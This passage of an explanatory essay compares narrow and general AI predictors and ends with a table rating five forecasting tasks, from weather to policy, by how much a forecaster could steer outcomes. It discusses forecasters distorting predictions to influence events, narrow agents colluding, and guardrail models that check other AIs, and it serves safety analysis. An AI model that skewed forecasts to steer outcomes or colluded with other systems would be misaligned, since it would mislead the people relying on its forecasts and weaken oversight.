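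Many narrow forecasts can also add up to a strong influence. Suppose 30 websites forecast the same election, each with a slope of 0.01. If the self-consistent forecast is 70%, a site acting alone would gain almost nothing by exaggerating, and its best-scoring forecast would be wrong by only 0.2 percentage points. But if all 30 sites buy their forecasts from one company, the forecasts move together and the combined slope is 0.3. A company that keeps whichever model scores best across all its sites would then favour one that is wrong by 10.5 points. Someone who inspected each website separately would not find the problem.

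Narrow systems might also coordinate with each other. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* accepts that narrow AI agents might be safe to operate if their abilities are limited enough, but warns that they could collude. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* questions whether there could be a single, isolated oracle, since building one would suggest that others can exist. A safety case for one narrow forecaster therefore has to account for the other systems whose forecasts its users read.

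### The reply from advocates of general predictors

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that dangerous agency comes from combining intelligence, goals and the ability to act, and that removing any one of them would prevent most risks of losing control. Narrow AI limits intelligence, while the general predictor the paper proposes would be intelligent but have no goals and very little ability to act. Bengio and colleagues have since developed that proposal into their consequence-invariant predictor. They want it to understand people well enough to predict deception and manipulation without deceiving or manipulating anyone, which is almost the opposite of what Kumar and Garrabrant recommend.

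Bengio and colleagues argue for a general predictor mainly because it would be useful. They expect an honest one to help with forecasting, scientific hypotheses and research, and to act as a guardrail that checks what other AI systems propose to do. The guardrail is the hardest of these uses for a narrow model. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* says that a guardrail must be at least as capable as the AI it guards. A model that knows only protein structure can't judge whether a persuasive message would harm its readers, because that requires knowing what persuades people.

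Hubinger and colleagues stress that if a safe method can't do what other AI systems can do, people will use the other systems. Their own method is also limited, because it asks a model to predict only what humans, not other AIs, could produce. They think this limit is acceptable because the method still covers anything a group of highly capable people could accomplish under perfect conditions in, say, five years. Most narrow prediction tasks allow a model to do much less than that.

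Supporters of narrow AI can argue that many valuable tasks don't need a general predictor. Michaud and colleagues suggest that a collection of narrow tools could reduce the risk of losing control and leave more decisions to people, because acting independently in the world takes a wide range of skills. They aren't sure narrow tools can match general ones. Developers should be able to extract the skills they need if a general model's ability is a large collection of separate skills, but a narrow model may never be as strong if that ability comes from a single method of reasoning.

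The usefulness argument is persuasive for questions that cross many subjects, but forecasts on those questions also have the most room to steer outcomes. It is not a reason to use a general predictor to forecast rain. The safety case for a general predictor also doesn't fully answer the concern about many systems, because Bengio and colleagues prove their bound for one predictor and leave the interaction of several to future work.

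### Five tasks compared

The following ratings are judgements based on the mechanisms and evidence for each kind of task, not measurements. "Room to steer" means how much a forecaster could gain by choosing answers for their effects, if its training or selection rewarded live results. The weather forecast can do great harm even though it offers no room to steer, so a low risk of steering is no reason to check a forecast less carefully.

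| Task | Influence on the predicted event | Room to steer | Harm if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomorrow's weather | None on the weather, though possibly some on a poorly guarded sensor | None, if the measurements are secure | High in a storm, when people may stay in a dangerous place |
| A protein's shape | None | None, if somebody fixes the list of test proteins in advance | Usually wasted laboratory work; more if nobody tests the prediction before relying on it |
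| A patient's risk of death | As large as the effect of the treatment that the forecast changes | Considerable near a treatment threshold | Severe for the patient, and repeated wherever hospitals use the model |
| Next week's share price | Negligible for an obscure forecaster, strong for a widely trusted one | Large if many people trade on the forecast, and larger if the forecaster also holds shares | Investors lose money, and a company that needs funds may fail |
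| An open-ended policy forecast | Unknown, but potentially large if a government acts on it | The largest of the five, with countless possible answers and few that anyone can check soon | Potentially national in scale and slow to detect |
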